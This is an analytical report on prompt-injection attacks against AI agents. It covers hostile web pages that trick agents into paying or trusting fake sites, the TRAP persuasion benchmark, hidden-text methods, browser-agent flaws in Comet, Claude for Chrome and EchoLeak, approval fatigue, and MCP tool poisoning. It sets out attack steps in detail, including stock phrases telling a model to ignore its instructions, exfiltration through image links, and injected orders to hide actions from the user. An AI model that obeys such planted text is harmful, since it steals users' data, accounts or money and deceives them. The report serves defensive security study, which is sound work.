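The first campaign depends on agents searching the web for help, as a coding agent might look for documentation when a developer asks it to fix an error in a Python program. The attacker wrote a documentation page for "requests-secure-v2", an invented library (a package of ready-made code), and filled the page's source with terms that developers search for when an installation fails. This technique, called search-engine poisoning, pushes a hostile page up the search results. The attacker also kept ten GitHub repositories that linked to this site and others like it, so agents could find the sites there too.

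The attacker put a false explanation of the error in two places that a human visitor would not see. One was a block of text placed far to the left of the visible screen. The other was a passage of JSON-LD, a format in which site owners describe a page's contents for search engines. In both, the attacker blamed the error on a missing licence key and offered a $3 developer licence as the fix. The JSON-LD included a link to a checkout page at Stripe, a payment processor. Zscaler thinks some agents may give structured fields like these more weight than ordinary page text, though this varies between products.

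The page also had instructions and code for agents that can spend cryptocurrency to send about 0.0012 ether to the attacker's wallet. After a successful transfer, the code generated and displayed a fake key. The agent would then have a key, as the documentation required, and could resume work on the developer's error. SC Media reports that comments in the code explain each step, including the generation of the fake key, and considers such heavy commenting typical of AI-generated code.

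The page also targeted people. A developer who opened it in a desktop browser saw the same two ways to pay. The hidden text made the same pitch to agents more directly, presenting payment as a routine part of the job. An agent that paid would still believe it was working on the user's task.

A price of $3 may help the attacker because it could fall below a spending limit or the amount at which a person has to approve a purchase. The operation sometimes asked for more. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already included one of the sites on Zscaler's list, a fake running blog. That page offered running shoes for $45, and its hidden text presented the purchase as a test that the agent would fail unless it bought them immediately.

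### Which models paid, and whether anyone lost money

Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and tested it with 26 models in a closed environment, using no real money. Four models paid: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the highest attack success rate in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

To measure the largest possible exposure, Zscaler gave the agent no spending limit and a system prompt that told it to operate independently. In a product that asks before every payment, the user could have refused a payment by any of the four models. But a real attacker could also keep rewriting the page until more models paid. The test measured the share of models that paid, not the chance that an agent in everyday use would pay. That chance depends on which models people connect to their cards and wallets,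 and on how often those agents reach such a page.

The attacker's wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested. Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used the same address in earlier frauds. The receipts are therefore not evidence that any agent paid. An agent could still have paid through the Stripe link, which would leave no trace in the wallet.

*AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, states in a summary labelled as AI-generated that the two campaigns caused financial losses. The evidence does not support that claim, since Zscaler reports payments by agents only in its own test.

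### The false DeBank site: misleading an agent about a fact

The second campaign used typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a web address that resembles a well-known one. The real DeBank is at debank.com, and the attacker's copy used an address ending in ".auction". The attacker filled the page's title and metadata with phrases people use to search for DeBank, and the JSON-LD falsely named debank.com as the publisher.

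The page had a hidden block of text for language models near the bottom. Some of it was commands to disregard earlier instructions, rank this address first for searches about DeBank, and leave the word "auction" out of any answer. The rest was false claims, including invented signs of trustworthiness and a statement that this was the verified DeBank site.

A web page can hijack an agent with a command, such as an instruction to rank a site first, or deceive it with a false claim. Suppose a user asks her agent to find the DeBank login page, and a page containing no commands claims that a fake site is the real one. If the agent believes the claim and gives her the link, it has followed only her instructions, but she may then type her details into a stranger's website.

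Users send agents to web pages to collect facts, so developers cannot train a model to ignore factual claims there as they can train it to ignore instructions. Filters that look for commands will also miss false claims, so the agent needs some way to check whether a claim is true.

Zscaler tested this by asking the same 26 models, now without payment tools, which addresses they could trust for DeBank. Every model rejected the false site when the researchers also supplied the official one. When they left out the official site but included other sources, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the false one. When they supplied only the false site, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

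Zscaler concludes that a known-good reference improves the result. This is plausible, since a model that sees two sites claiming to be DeBank can compare them, but the evidence is slight. The reference reduced the errors from one model in 26 to none. The two errors also came from different models, and GPT-5.4 made its error when it had more material to compare, which suggests that chance played a part. The question may have made the task easier by telling the models to judge trustworthiness, which a user who just wants to log in would not do. The page mixed commands with false claims, so the test cannot show which misled the two models.

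### Persuading an agent to click

Attackers can also give an agent a reason to follow their command. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tests which reasons work. Agents attempted 18 ordinary tasks, such as reading out the details of a calendar event, on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. The researchers placed a text with a button or link in a field that any user of the site could edit. Each text combined one of seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority or scarcity, with one of five techniques known to manipulate language models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked and landed on the attacker's site.

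Agents clicked in 25 per cent of 3,780 runs on six models from 2025. The rate ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5 to 43 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Meta's LLaMA 4 Maverick had the second-lowest rate, 17 per cent, but it completed only 22 per cent of tasks when there was no attack, so its low rate may reflect poor general ability more than an ability to resist the attack.

The persuasion technique made a moderate difference. Texts that appealed to what other people do succeeded in about 32 per cent of runs, and texts that appealed to a shared identity in about 18 per cent. Whether the trap was a button or a link mattered more. In a direct comparison on one email task, three models clicked a button in 46 to 66 per cent of runs and a link in 6 to 9 per cent. The position of the text also mattered. On the copy of LinkedIn, where the task was to check a candidate's right to work, text in the candidate's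 "About" section succeeded far more often than the same kind of text in a random post.

The researchers then reworded two sets of texts to fit the user's task. For a question about a meeting, they changed a generic phrase about accessing "the content" to one about accessing the meeting details. They changed at most a fifth of the wording, and the attack success rate rose from 3.3 to 18.6 per cent on the calendar site and from 6.7 to 16.7 per cent on the food-delivery site. These were the two most vulnerable tasks and the samples were small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other sites. The increase is consistent with the fake library page, where the attacker offered a fix for the error that had led the agent to search.

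The benchmark stops once the agent clicks through to the attacker's site, on the reasoning that the attacker then controls everything the agent reads next. It does not test whether the click leads to a theft. Its texts are also commands with reasons attached, so the 25 per cent figure does not show how often a purely false statement would succeed.

### What people see and what agents receive

A browser builds the page people see from source code and style rules, which control colour, size and position. Many agents skip this step. Their software copies the text from the source into the agent's context and discards the style rules, including those that made some of the text invisible. An attacker can therefore include text that these agents read but people can't see, by shrinking it to a single pixel, matching its colour to the background, moving it off the screen or marking it as not for display.

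Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, describes a small test in which he published an imitation council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions for AI assistants, one in plain view and five hidden in different ways. Four reached the model as ordinary text, including one in white text on a white background and one in a block marked as not for display. The software dropped the other two, one in a source-code comment and one in the written description of an image.

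Products differ in which parts of a page they pass to the agent. Greshake and colleagues reached Bing Chat through comments, which Saxton's software removed. Some agents read metadata such as JSON-LD, and others discard it. An attacker who does not know which software will visit can repeat the message in several places. Unit 42 found one page with 24 separate injection attempts, some of which the attacker had labelled by method.

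A page can also change after it loads. On the same page, a script decoded some of the instructions and inserted them after a security scanner that reads only the original source would have finished. A site can also check who is visiting. Every request to a website carries an internet address and usually a line identifying the visiting software, and a script on the page can look for signs of automation, such as the absence of mouse movements. The site's owner can then send a hostile page to agents and a harmless one to everybody else. A person who opens the page to check what the agent saw would find nothing hostile, even in the source code.

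An agent that works only from screenshots avoids hidden text but still reads plain, visible text, which was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8 per cent. Some attackers may count on people not reading footers, and others may not care whether people notice the text.

### How common hostile pages are

The largest scan comes from Google, whose threat-intelligence teams searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a monthly snapshot of two to three billion web pages. They first looked for known attack phrases, such as commands to ignore a model's instructions. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each passage belonged in its document, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because security researchers quote the same phrases when they write about the attacks. Unit 42's article, for example, begins with a note telling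 AI agents not to follow the examples in it.

Google found many pranks, such as hidden requests that an assistant change its tone. Other site owners wanted assistants to add context to summaries, recommend their business or stay off their site. One tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few texts were designed to steal data, and several contained commands to delete the files on the user's machine. Google thought those commands unlikely to succeed and saw no significant number of advanced attacks. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute figures, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

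Forcepoint, another security company, published ten examples in the same week of April 2026. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents them as proof that attackers are using the method. Two of the ten seek money. One gives an agent step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and the other steers payments towards a donation link. The aims of the rest vary. One site owner hid a text that cites copyright, tells the model to refuse questions about the page and asks for a poem about corn instead. Another wanted credit for his articles and the word "cows" scattered through any summary. A third text demands a secret key but also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise, so it may be part of one.

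These lists overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate the problem. The $5,000 request and the running-shoe site that Zscaler listed in July both also appear among the twelve cases that Unit 42 had published in March. In Unit 42's data, the most common aim was making a model produce irrelevant output (28.6 per cent), followed by destroying data (14.2 per cent).

Later, narrower scans found very few injection attempts. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, searched the headers (technical lines that a server sends before a page) of 217 million web responses. She found headers addressed to AI agents on 7,959 sites, including 30 injection attempts. Her company, Signals Corps, also checked llms.txt files, which site owners write for language models, on 113,457 sites and found injection attempts in two. Signals Corps sells protection for agents, so it would have had reason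 to publicise a larger number.

### Pranks or the start of something worse

A sceptic could conclude from these findings that the danger is mostly theoretical. Google mainly found individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Several of the alarming examples might not reach a model. Sewani, for example, found the $5,000 request in a source-code comment, one of the two places that Saxton's software ignored.

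But the scans are much better at finding crude attacks than subtle ones. Google and Forcepoint searched for stock phrases about ignoring instructions. In the persuasion benchmark, texts built on such phrases succeeded in about 15 per cent of runs, the lowest rate of the five types, while the most successful type reached about 31 per cent. The false publisher's name on the DeBank copy contains no stock phrase. A site that checks its visitors can also show a clean page to a crawler, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. A low count of crude attacks is therefore weak evidence that effective ones are rare.

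The campaign behind the fake library suggests that attackers are already organised. Whoever ran it had ten repositories, a family of sites aimed at different tasks, two payment methods, and at least one site that researchers had reported four months earlier. Sewani argues the same point from a template that appeared on several sites, but that is weak evidence because jokes and test snippets also spread by copying. The page Unit 42 reported with 24 injection attempts also had a commercial purpose. It advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and its hidden texts were meant to make an automated advertising reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this worked on a reviewer in use.

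Google expects attacks to increase in number and quality, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can use agents to write the pages. This forecast rests on future incentives, and the 32 per cent rise over three months is weak evidence for it. The number of pages can also overstate the risk, by including joke pages that no agent visits, or understate it, because a single false page at the top of the search results for a common error could reach every agent that looks up that error.

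### The two campaigns by the five questions

| Question | Fake Python library | False DeBank site |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary, and what can they write to? | An unidentified fraudster with their own websites and GitHub repositories | An unidentified fraudster with a look-alike web address |
| How does the attack reach the agent? | Search results and links from GitHub | Search results |
| What privileges does the agent need? | A payment card or cryptocurrency wallet | Only the ability to read pages and answer the user |
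| What harm follows? | A small payment for a worthless key | The user trusts a false site and may give it account or wallet details |
| Who could notice? | The user, from a receipt or card statement; the payment processor | The user, from the web address; DeBank; the search engine |

Both attackers left the user's other accounts alone, unlike attackers who hijack a browser agent to take data from the services it is logged in to.

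These attacks need checks at different points. Conventional software between the model and the payment tool can stop the fake library attack by holding every purchase from an unfamiliar seller until the user approves it, but only if the user questions a plausible $3 charge for a tool she has never heard of. With the false DeBank site, the harmful step is an answer containing a link, so there is no payment or other tool call for such software to stop. The address has to be checked before the agent answers, against a record that the page's author cannot edit, such as the user's bookmarks or a maintained list of official sites.

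## Assistants with access to private accounts: browser agents and EchoLeak

An agent that works in its user's own browser can use every account the user is logged in to. Perplexity's browser, Comet, and Anthropic's Chrome extension, Claude for Chrome, both work this way. Other assistants, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, reach an employee's mail and files through the employer's systems. In either case, a stranger's text and the user's private data can end up in the same context.

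### The same-origin policy

When a person logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session. The browser sends the cookie back with each later request, so the user does not have to log in again for every page. Without further rules, a recipe site could run a script that requested a visitor's inbox, and the mail service would receive a valid cookie and return the messages.

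Browsers prevent this with the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of protocol, site name and port number. A script from one origin can read data from that origin but not from another, unless the other site allows it. The recipe site's script can still make the browser send a request to the mail service, but the script can't read the reply.

Attackers found two main ways around the policy. In cross-site scripting (XSS), they get a site to display text that the browser runs as a script with that site's origin. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in, such as a request to change an email address. The attacker can't read the reply but may not need it. Web developers spent years building defences against both.

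The policy restricts scripts but leaves users free to move data between sites themselves. A person can read a code in her mailbox and type it into another site. A browser agent acting for her can open the mailbox in one tab, take what it reads into its context and type it into another tab, and the browser treats each step as hers. A hostile page that hijacks the agent can therefore obtain data that its own scripts could not read.

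### How browser tools move data between sites

The security company Trail of Bits tested several browser agents, and its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) divides these systems into four trust zones. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state. Third-party servers run the model, so anything in the context also leaves the user's control. Browsing origins are the sites the user visits, each with its own private data. The external network is everything else, including the attacker's pages. Each of the agent's tools moves data from one zone to another.

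| Tool | Where the data goes | Name of the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a page or opening an attachment | From the external network into the chat context | Injection |
| Reading an account or the browsing history | From a browsing origin into the chat context, and on to the model's servers | Context in |
| Logging in to a site or adding to the history | From the chat context into a browsing origin | Reverse context in |
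| Sending web requests, clicking or typing | From the chat context to the external network | Context out |

The lethal trifecta consists of injection, context in and context out. It does not include "reverse context in", a harm in which the attacker changes something on the user's side. In one test, a page led the agent to open a login link for an account the attacker controlled. The user could then have typed private information into that account, believing it was her own.

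The other attacks resembled older web flaws. A prepared document made an agent state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, which Trail of Bits compares to an XSS attack that alters what a page displays. When the user asked for a summary, a hostile direct message on Instagram made the agent leak names of contacts or pieces of other messages. This corresponds to persistent XSS, in which a site stores the attacker's script and serves it to visitors. The attack closest to CSRF made an agent fetch data from a service where the user was logged in and send it elsewhere. This was more useful to the attacker than an ordinary forged request, because the agent could read the reply.

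Limiting which sites an agent may contact did not reliably stop the leaks. The testers put data into the name of a non-existent subdomain of a permitted site, and anyone watching the unencrypted lookup of that name could read the data. They also hid data in web search terms.

Trail of Bits demonstrated these attacks on real products but gave no success rates and reported no victims. It did not name the products because their vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so outsiders cannot check whether the vendors have fixed the flaws.

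Its main proposal is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the conversation. The agent could send requests anywhere if the list was empty, only to the listed origin if there was one, and nowhere if there were two or more, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model. A web search would count as several origins.

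The rule would block theft between sites but make the agent much less useful. Applied strictly, it would let an agent shopping for a kettle search the web but not open any of the shops it found. It would also fail to prevent theft within a single site. An agent that had read only Instagram could still contact Instagram, so a hostile message could make it send the stolen names through Instagram's own chat.

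### Comet: from a Reddit comment to a stolen account

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, published a complete attack on Comet in August 2025. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser with its own assistant. Their demonstration went as follows:

1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it.
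2. A user opens the discussion and presses Comet's button for summarising the page. Comet sends part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request.
3. The agent opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
4. The agent starts a new login with that address, using a variant of Perplexity's web address that the browser treats as a different site. Perplexity emails the user a one-time password.
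5. The agent opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the password.
6. The agent posts the email address and the password as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The attacker can then take over the Perplexity account without the user doing anything after pressing the button. A one-time password is supposed to prove that whoever enters it controls the mailbox, but it doesn't prove that if an agent can read the mailbox and pass the password on. The attacker doesn't need a server to receive the data, because Reddit publishes it.

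Trail of Bits' proposed rule would have stopped this attack at the third step, since Reddit would have been the only origin on the list. Chaikin and Sahib suggest less strict measures. They want browsers to separate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, and they question why an assistant needs access to email to summarise a Reddit discussion. They also want the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending an email.

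Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity released a first fix two days later, which Brave found incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that a later fix worked, but after publication Brave found that Comet still had not fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave demonstrated the flaw and reported no use of it against real users. Chaikin and Sahib later described further flaws in Comet and other AI browsers in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, and called the problem systemic. Working from screenshots therefore does not fully protect an agent against text that people can't see.

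### Claude for Chrome: forged requests from other extensions

Claude for Chrome shares the browser with any other extensions the user has installed. Most of the flaws that researchers reported in it in 2026 cause the extension's code to treat an attacker's request as the user's. The attacker can then give the agent orders without planting text in a page and relying on the model to follow it.

ShadowPrompt, an early attack on the Claude Chrome extension, only required the user to visit a hostile website. According to the security site BeyondMachines, a hidden frame on the page could use a flaw in a third-party component to run a script inside a subdomain that the extension trusted. The script could then send instructions to Claude. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.41, released on 15 January 2026. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*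 puts the number of extension users at more than three million.

The security company LayerX reported the next flaw, ClaudeBleed, on 27 April. The extension accepted messages from any script running on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, and did not check who had put the script there. Another extension, even one with no special permissions, could insert a script into the site and send Claude any instruction. In LayerX's demonstrations, Claude shared a private file from Google Drive, copied source code from a private repository, and emailed an outsider a summary of the user's last five messages before deleting the sent email.

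Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but LayerX got past this by sending "yes" repeatedly until Claude proceeded. When Claude refused to share certain files, LayerX's script renamed the page's "Share" button "Request feedback" and told Claude to click it. LayerX described Claude as a confused deputy. Anthropic's update of 6 May added approval requests in a side panel that other extensions could not click. The update still did not check who was sending Claude instructions, and LayerX found a way to open a second panel that skipped the approvals.

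Anthropic also stopped outside callers from sending their own text and limited them to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Manifold Security could still start any of the nine from another extension. Claude for Chrome began a task when someone clicked a certain element on claude.ai, and a script could forge that click. Browsers mark each click as genuine or script-generated, but Claude for Chrome did not check the mark.

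In the default mode, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the first mode and 9.6 in the second. It also found that the side panel would skip all permission checks if its address contained a certain setting. Only the extension could build such an address, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to exploit this.

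Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and closed both reports. It said that the open ClaudeBleed report already covered the forged click, and that the extension used the other setting only for tasks the user had told it to run unattended. The second argument is reasonable if the setting is considered alone, but LayerX had used another extension to open an unapproved panel weeks before. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* reports that eight releases left the relevant code unchanged. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 and found both faults still there, and no patch existed as of 14 July.

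On 26 August, Anthropic released the extension to all paying customers. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, says that a classifier, a separate model that labels actions acceptable or unacceptable, now compares each action with the user's original request. If an action passes, Claude takes it without asking the user, unless the user has switched this off. The announcement presents the classifier as a defence against prompt injection and does not mention the forged click. If the forged click still worked in that release, the classifier might not have stopped it, because the attacker's task would have looked like the user's original request.

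Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026) described another flaw, which let a browser extension that controlled claude.ai send orders to Claude on a desktop computer through a feature called Claude Dispatch. His script submitted four prompts and clicked the "Allow" buttons itself. Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar software package, but went ahead after a reassuring message written as if by the user. The package only opened the calculator, which showed that an attacker could run programs on the machine. That machine could be a different computer from the one with the extension, such as a work laptop signed in to the same account.

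Weizman sent his report to Anthropic in May. Anthropic accepted it and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October. Weizman says two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions, allow the same attack.

Researchers demonstrated all of these flaws, and there are no known victims. However, an attack might leave few signs, because the browser's activity and network connections can look normal while it happens, according to TechRadar. For every flaw except ShadowPrompt, the attacker has to get a hostile extension onto the user's machine. ClaudeBleed lets an extension with no permissions access the user's mail, but it adds little for an extension that can already read all of the user's pages.

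Making a model better at resisting planted text does not repair faults of this kind. Manifold's attack worked whichever Claude model the user had chosen, because the error was in the extension's code. This limits what we can conclude from Anthropic's low attack success rates for browser use. @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供*, a Japanese report on the August release, describes the test behind the newest figures. Professional testers wrote attacks for 129 scenarios, and Anthropic ran each scenario ten times. Attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time without added safeguards, and none succeeded when Anthropic added safeguards that included the new classifier.

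A year earlier, the best safeguards in the extension's pilot had let 11.2 per cent of attacks through, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. The improvement is real, but its size is hard to measure because the two tests used different attacks. Willison wrote in August 2025 that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". The newer figures are evidence against his view on planted text, but they do not settle the question. The testers had written their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and not against the classifier, and the test did not cover forged requests.

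### EchoLeak: the same theft by email

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found it in January 2025. An attacker could exploit it by sending one email to an employee, who did not have to open the email or click anything.

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context. These passages can include text from an email sent from outside the company. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) uses Aim Labs' account to reconstruct the attack, which had to get past a defence at almost every step.

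| Step | Defence it got past | Condition of the lethal trifecta |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sends an email worded like a normal business request to a colleague | A classifier trained to detect injections | Exposure to untrusted content |
| The employee later asks Copilot about work, and the search adds the email to the context along with internal material | None; Copilot mixed outside mail with internal files | Access to private data |
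| Copilot follows the email and writes sensitive details into the address of an image in its answer | A filter that removed outside links, but missed one way of writing them | A way to communicate with the outside |
| The employee's screen loads the image automatically, and the request carries the details to the attacker | A list of permitted sites, which included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses | A way to communicate with the outside |

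The Teams service was a second confused deputy. The browser would not contact the attacker's server directly, but it allowed requests to the Teams service, which fetched the address on its behalf. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Researchers call the attack "zero-click", although the employee had to use Copilot in the ordinary way. Copilot could not send email, and neither it nor the employee had to take any step that looked like sending data. The leak happened while the program displayed an answer, which products would not normally ask permission to do.

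Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the flaw became public on 11 June. It later removed certain links and images from incoming mail and let customers keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had accessed sensitive user data.

EchoLeak was therefore also a demonstration, on a product that many companies used. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system. This overstates how new it was, since Willison (2025) described it as a variant of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products.

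### What three kinds of agent could lose to the same page

The harm from a hostile page depends mostly on what the agent reading it can access. Suppose three agents open the Reddit discussion from the Comet attack and all obey the hidden comment.

| Agent | What it can reach | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| A summarising assistant with no logins | The page and the conversation | A false summary; also the conversation itself, if the assistant can load images or open links |
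| A browser agent with the user's logins | Mail, files and other accounts | Private data, accounts that send login codes by email, and messages sent or files deleted in the user's name |
| An agent that can also pay | The same accounts, and a card or wallet | All of the above, and money up to the spending limit |

A product's name is a poor guide to which row it belongs in. Copilot mainly summarised, but it could read private files and its answers could load images, so its users could lose data that a summariser with no logins could not have accessed. A browser agent may also be able to pay without a payment tool if the user is logged in to a shop that has stored her card. The developer of a payment tool can cap each purchase at a fixed sum, but no equivalent cap limits the damage from a stolen mailbox, because an attacker may be able to use its contents to get into other accounts.

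Some vendors set extra limits on what their browser agents can do. Anthropic's 2025 pilot blocked financial sites. Digital Trends' *Claude can now pull data from your browser tabs* reports that the August 2026 version still asks the user before making a purchase or sharing personal information.

### Confirmation prompts and approval by habit

A confirmation prompt shows the user an action and waits for approval, so it can stop an attack that has already fooled the model. In the default mode of Claude for Chrome, an approval box was the only protection for the user's mail against a forged click. This protection works only if the attacker cannot click the box. LayerX could not reach the side panel's prompts directly, but Weizman's script could press the buttons on the Dispatch page.

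Users of Anthropic's coding agent also approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a test with known dangerous commands, in which testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent, according to Hyrax, a site for software developers that summarised Anthropic's results. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier caught 89 per cent of the same commands, and its rate did not fall.

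Anthropic used these results to justify giving the classifier a larger role, so it had a stake in the comparison. The test also covered commands for a coding agent, which can be harder to judge than a request to send an email. But reports from users are consistent with the results. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not the commands inside it.

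Even a clear prompt can omit information needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that this information may lie elsewhere in the task. In the Comet attack, a request to open Gmail would have looked odd to a user who had asked for a summary of Reddit. If she had instead asked the agent to fix a login problem, the same request would have looked normal, and only the earlier steps would have revealed the attack.

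The user's role also makes suspicion less likely. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how people respond to compromised agents, contrasts these agents with phishing emails, which arrive unasked from strangers. A person who has given an agent a job is waiting for it to finish, and her attention shifts from whether something is safe to whether the job is done.

Payments add to the number of prompts. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) finds this problem in A2A, a standard that agents use to communicate, because A2A requires separate confirmation for each payment or delegated task. A user who has confirmed twenty small purchases in a row may not read the next prompt. Requiring confirmation only above a certain price reduces the number of prompts but lets through small charges, such as the $3 for the fake software licence.

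Researchers have proposed fewer and better approval prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing users whether they can undo an action and reserving stronger warnings for actions they cannot undo. Asking users to approve plans may also help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, against 3 per cent of single actions, which suggests that they read the plans. But users who approve a plan before the agent has read a hostile page cannot see what the page will make it do. Their approval protects them only if software then prevents the agent from deviating from the plan.

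Another option is to let software decide when to ask for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) identified prompts that adapt to risk as the only design said to combine few interruptions with high security, and found no product that used it. Anthropic's browser classifier now comes close, as Anthropic tells users that it blocks a suspicious action or pauses it for approval. Automated reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's reviewer missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the company's own test, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which such systems missed some overreaching actions when the request was ambiguous.

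Confirmation prompts are therefore most useful as a last check on rare actions that are hard to reverse, such as a large payment or a message to a new recipient. They offer much less protection when they appear before every click, and they could not have stopped EchoLeak.

### The flaws by the five questions

| Question | Comet | Claude for Chrome, July 2026 | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary, and what can they write to? | Anyone who can post a comment on a page the user may summarise | The maker of another extension that can run a script on claude.ai | Anyone who can email an employee |
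| How does the attack reach the agent? | The user asks for a summary of the page | A forged click starts one of nine fixed tasks | Copilot's search retrieves the email |
| What privileges does the agent have? | All of the browser's logged-in accounts | The user's logged-in accounts, within the nine tasks | Read access to the employee's mail and files |
| What harm follows? | Theft of a login code and takeover of an account | Unrequested reading of mail, documents or calendar | Exfiltration of internal data |
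| Who could notice? | The user, from the agent's activity or the reply on Reddit | The user, if an approval box appears | Microsoft or the employer, from network records; the employee would see at most a broken image |
| Exploited or demonstrated? | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated; Microsoft says no attacker accessed user data |
| State of the fix | Incomplete at Brave's last update | No patch as of 14 July 2026 | Fixed in May 2025 |

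## Third-party tools and skills that carry hostile instructions

In the Comet and EchoLeak attacks, the agent read hostile text while it worked on a request. Text from a third-party tool can reach an agent earlier, because the program running the agent adds a description of every connected tool to the context before the model makes its first call. Whoever writes that description can use it to give the agent instructions.

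### How an agent learns what a tool does

According to *Architecture overview*, part of the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation, the user's application connects to each MCP server and requests a list of its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool needs. The application then gives the model a combined list of the tools from all the servers.

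The model needs tool descriptions and has to follow some of the instructions in them. The author of a weather tool might ask for city names in English, for example. Developers therefore cannot train a model to ignore every instruction in a description, and a hostile author can add instructions that have nothing to do with the tool. An agent may also use another agent as a tool, and the other agent's description of itself then carries the same risk.

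Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack "tool poisoning". Invariant, which sells security software for agents, wrote a tool that adds two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a popular program for writing code with an agent. In the tool's description, the researchers told the model to read a settings file and a private login key, and to pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. Cursor's agent did so. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its confirmation box did not show the full input, so the user could not see the key.

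A hostile description can also stay inactive until a particular moment. In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), the description directs the model to forward the whole conversation once the user types a chosen phrase, such as "thank you".

Neither company reported how often its attack worked. MCPTox, a benchmark from August 2025, tested 20 agents with 1,312 poisoned cases based on real MCP servers. According to AI Central's *The Model Context Problem*, attacks on OpenAI's o1-mini succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time, and more capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they followed instructions better. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents.

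### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined a hostile description with a change after approval, which Invariant calls a "rug pull". The demonstration, published in April 2025, went as follows:

1. A user connects an agent to a trusted MCP server that reads and sends her WhatsApp messages. She also adds the attacker's server, which offers a random fact of the day. The description is harmless and she approves the tool.
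2. The next time the attacker's server starts, it supplies a different description for the same tool. The user's application passes the new text to the model without notifying her of the change.
3. In the new text, the attacker instructs the model to redirect every WhatsApp message to a certain phone number and to attach the user's earlier messages. The attacker presents the number as a relay that will forward each message, and tells the model not to mention it to the user.
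4. The user asks the agent to send someone a short message. The agent calls the genuine WhatsApp tool, but with the attacker's number and the message history.
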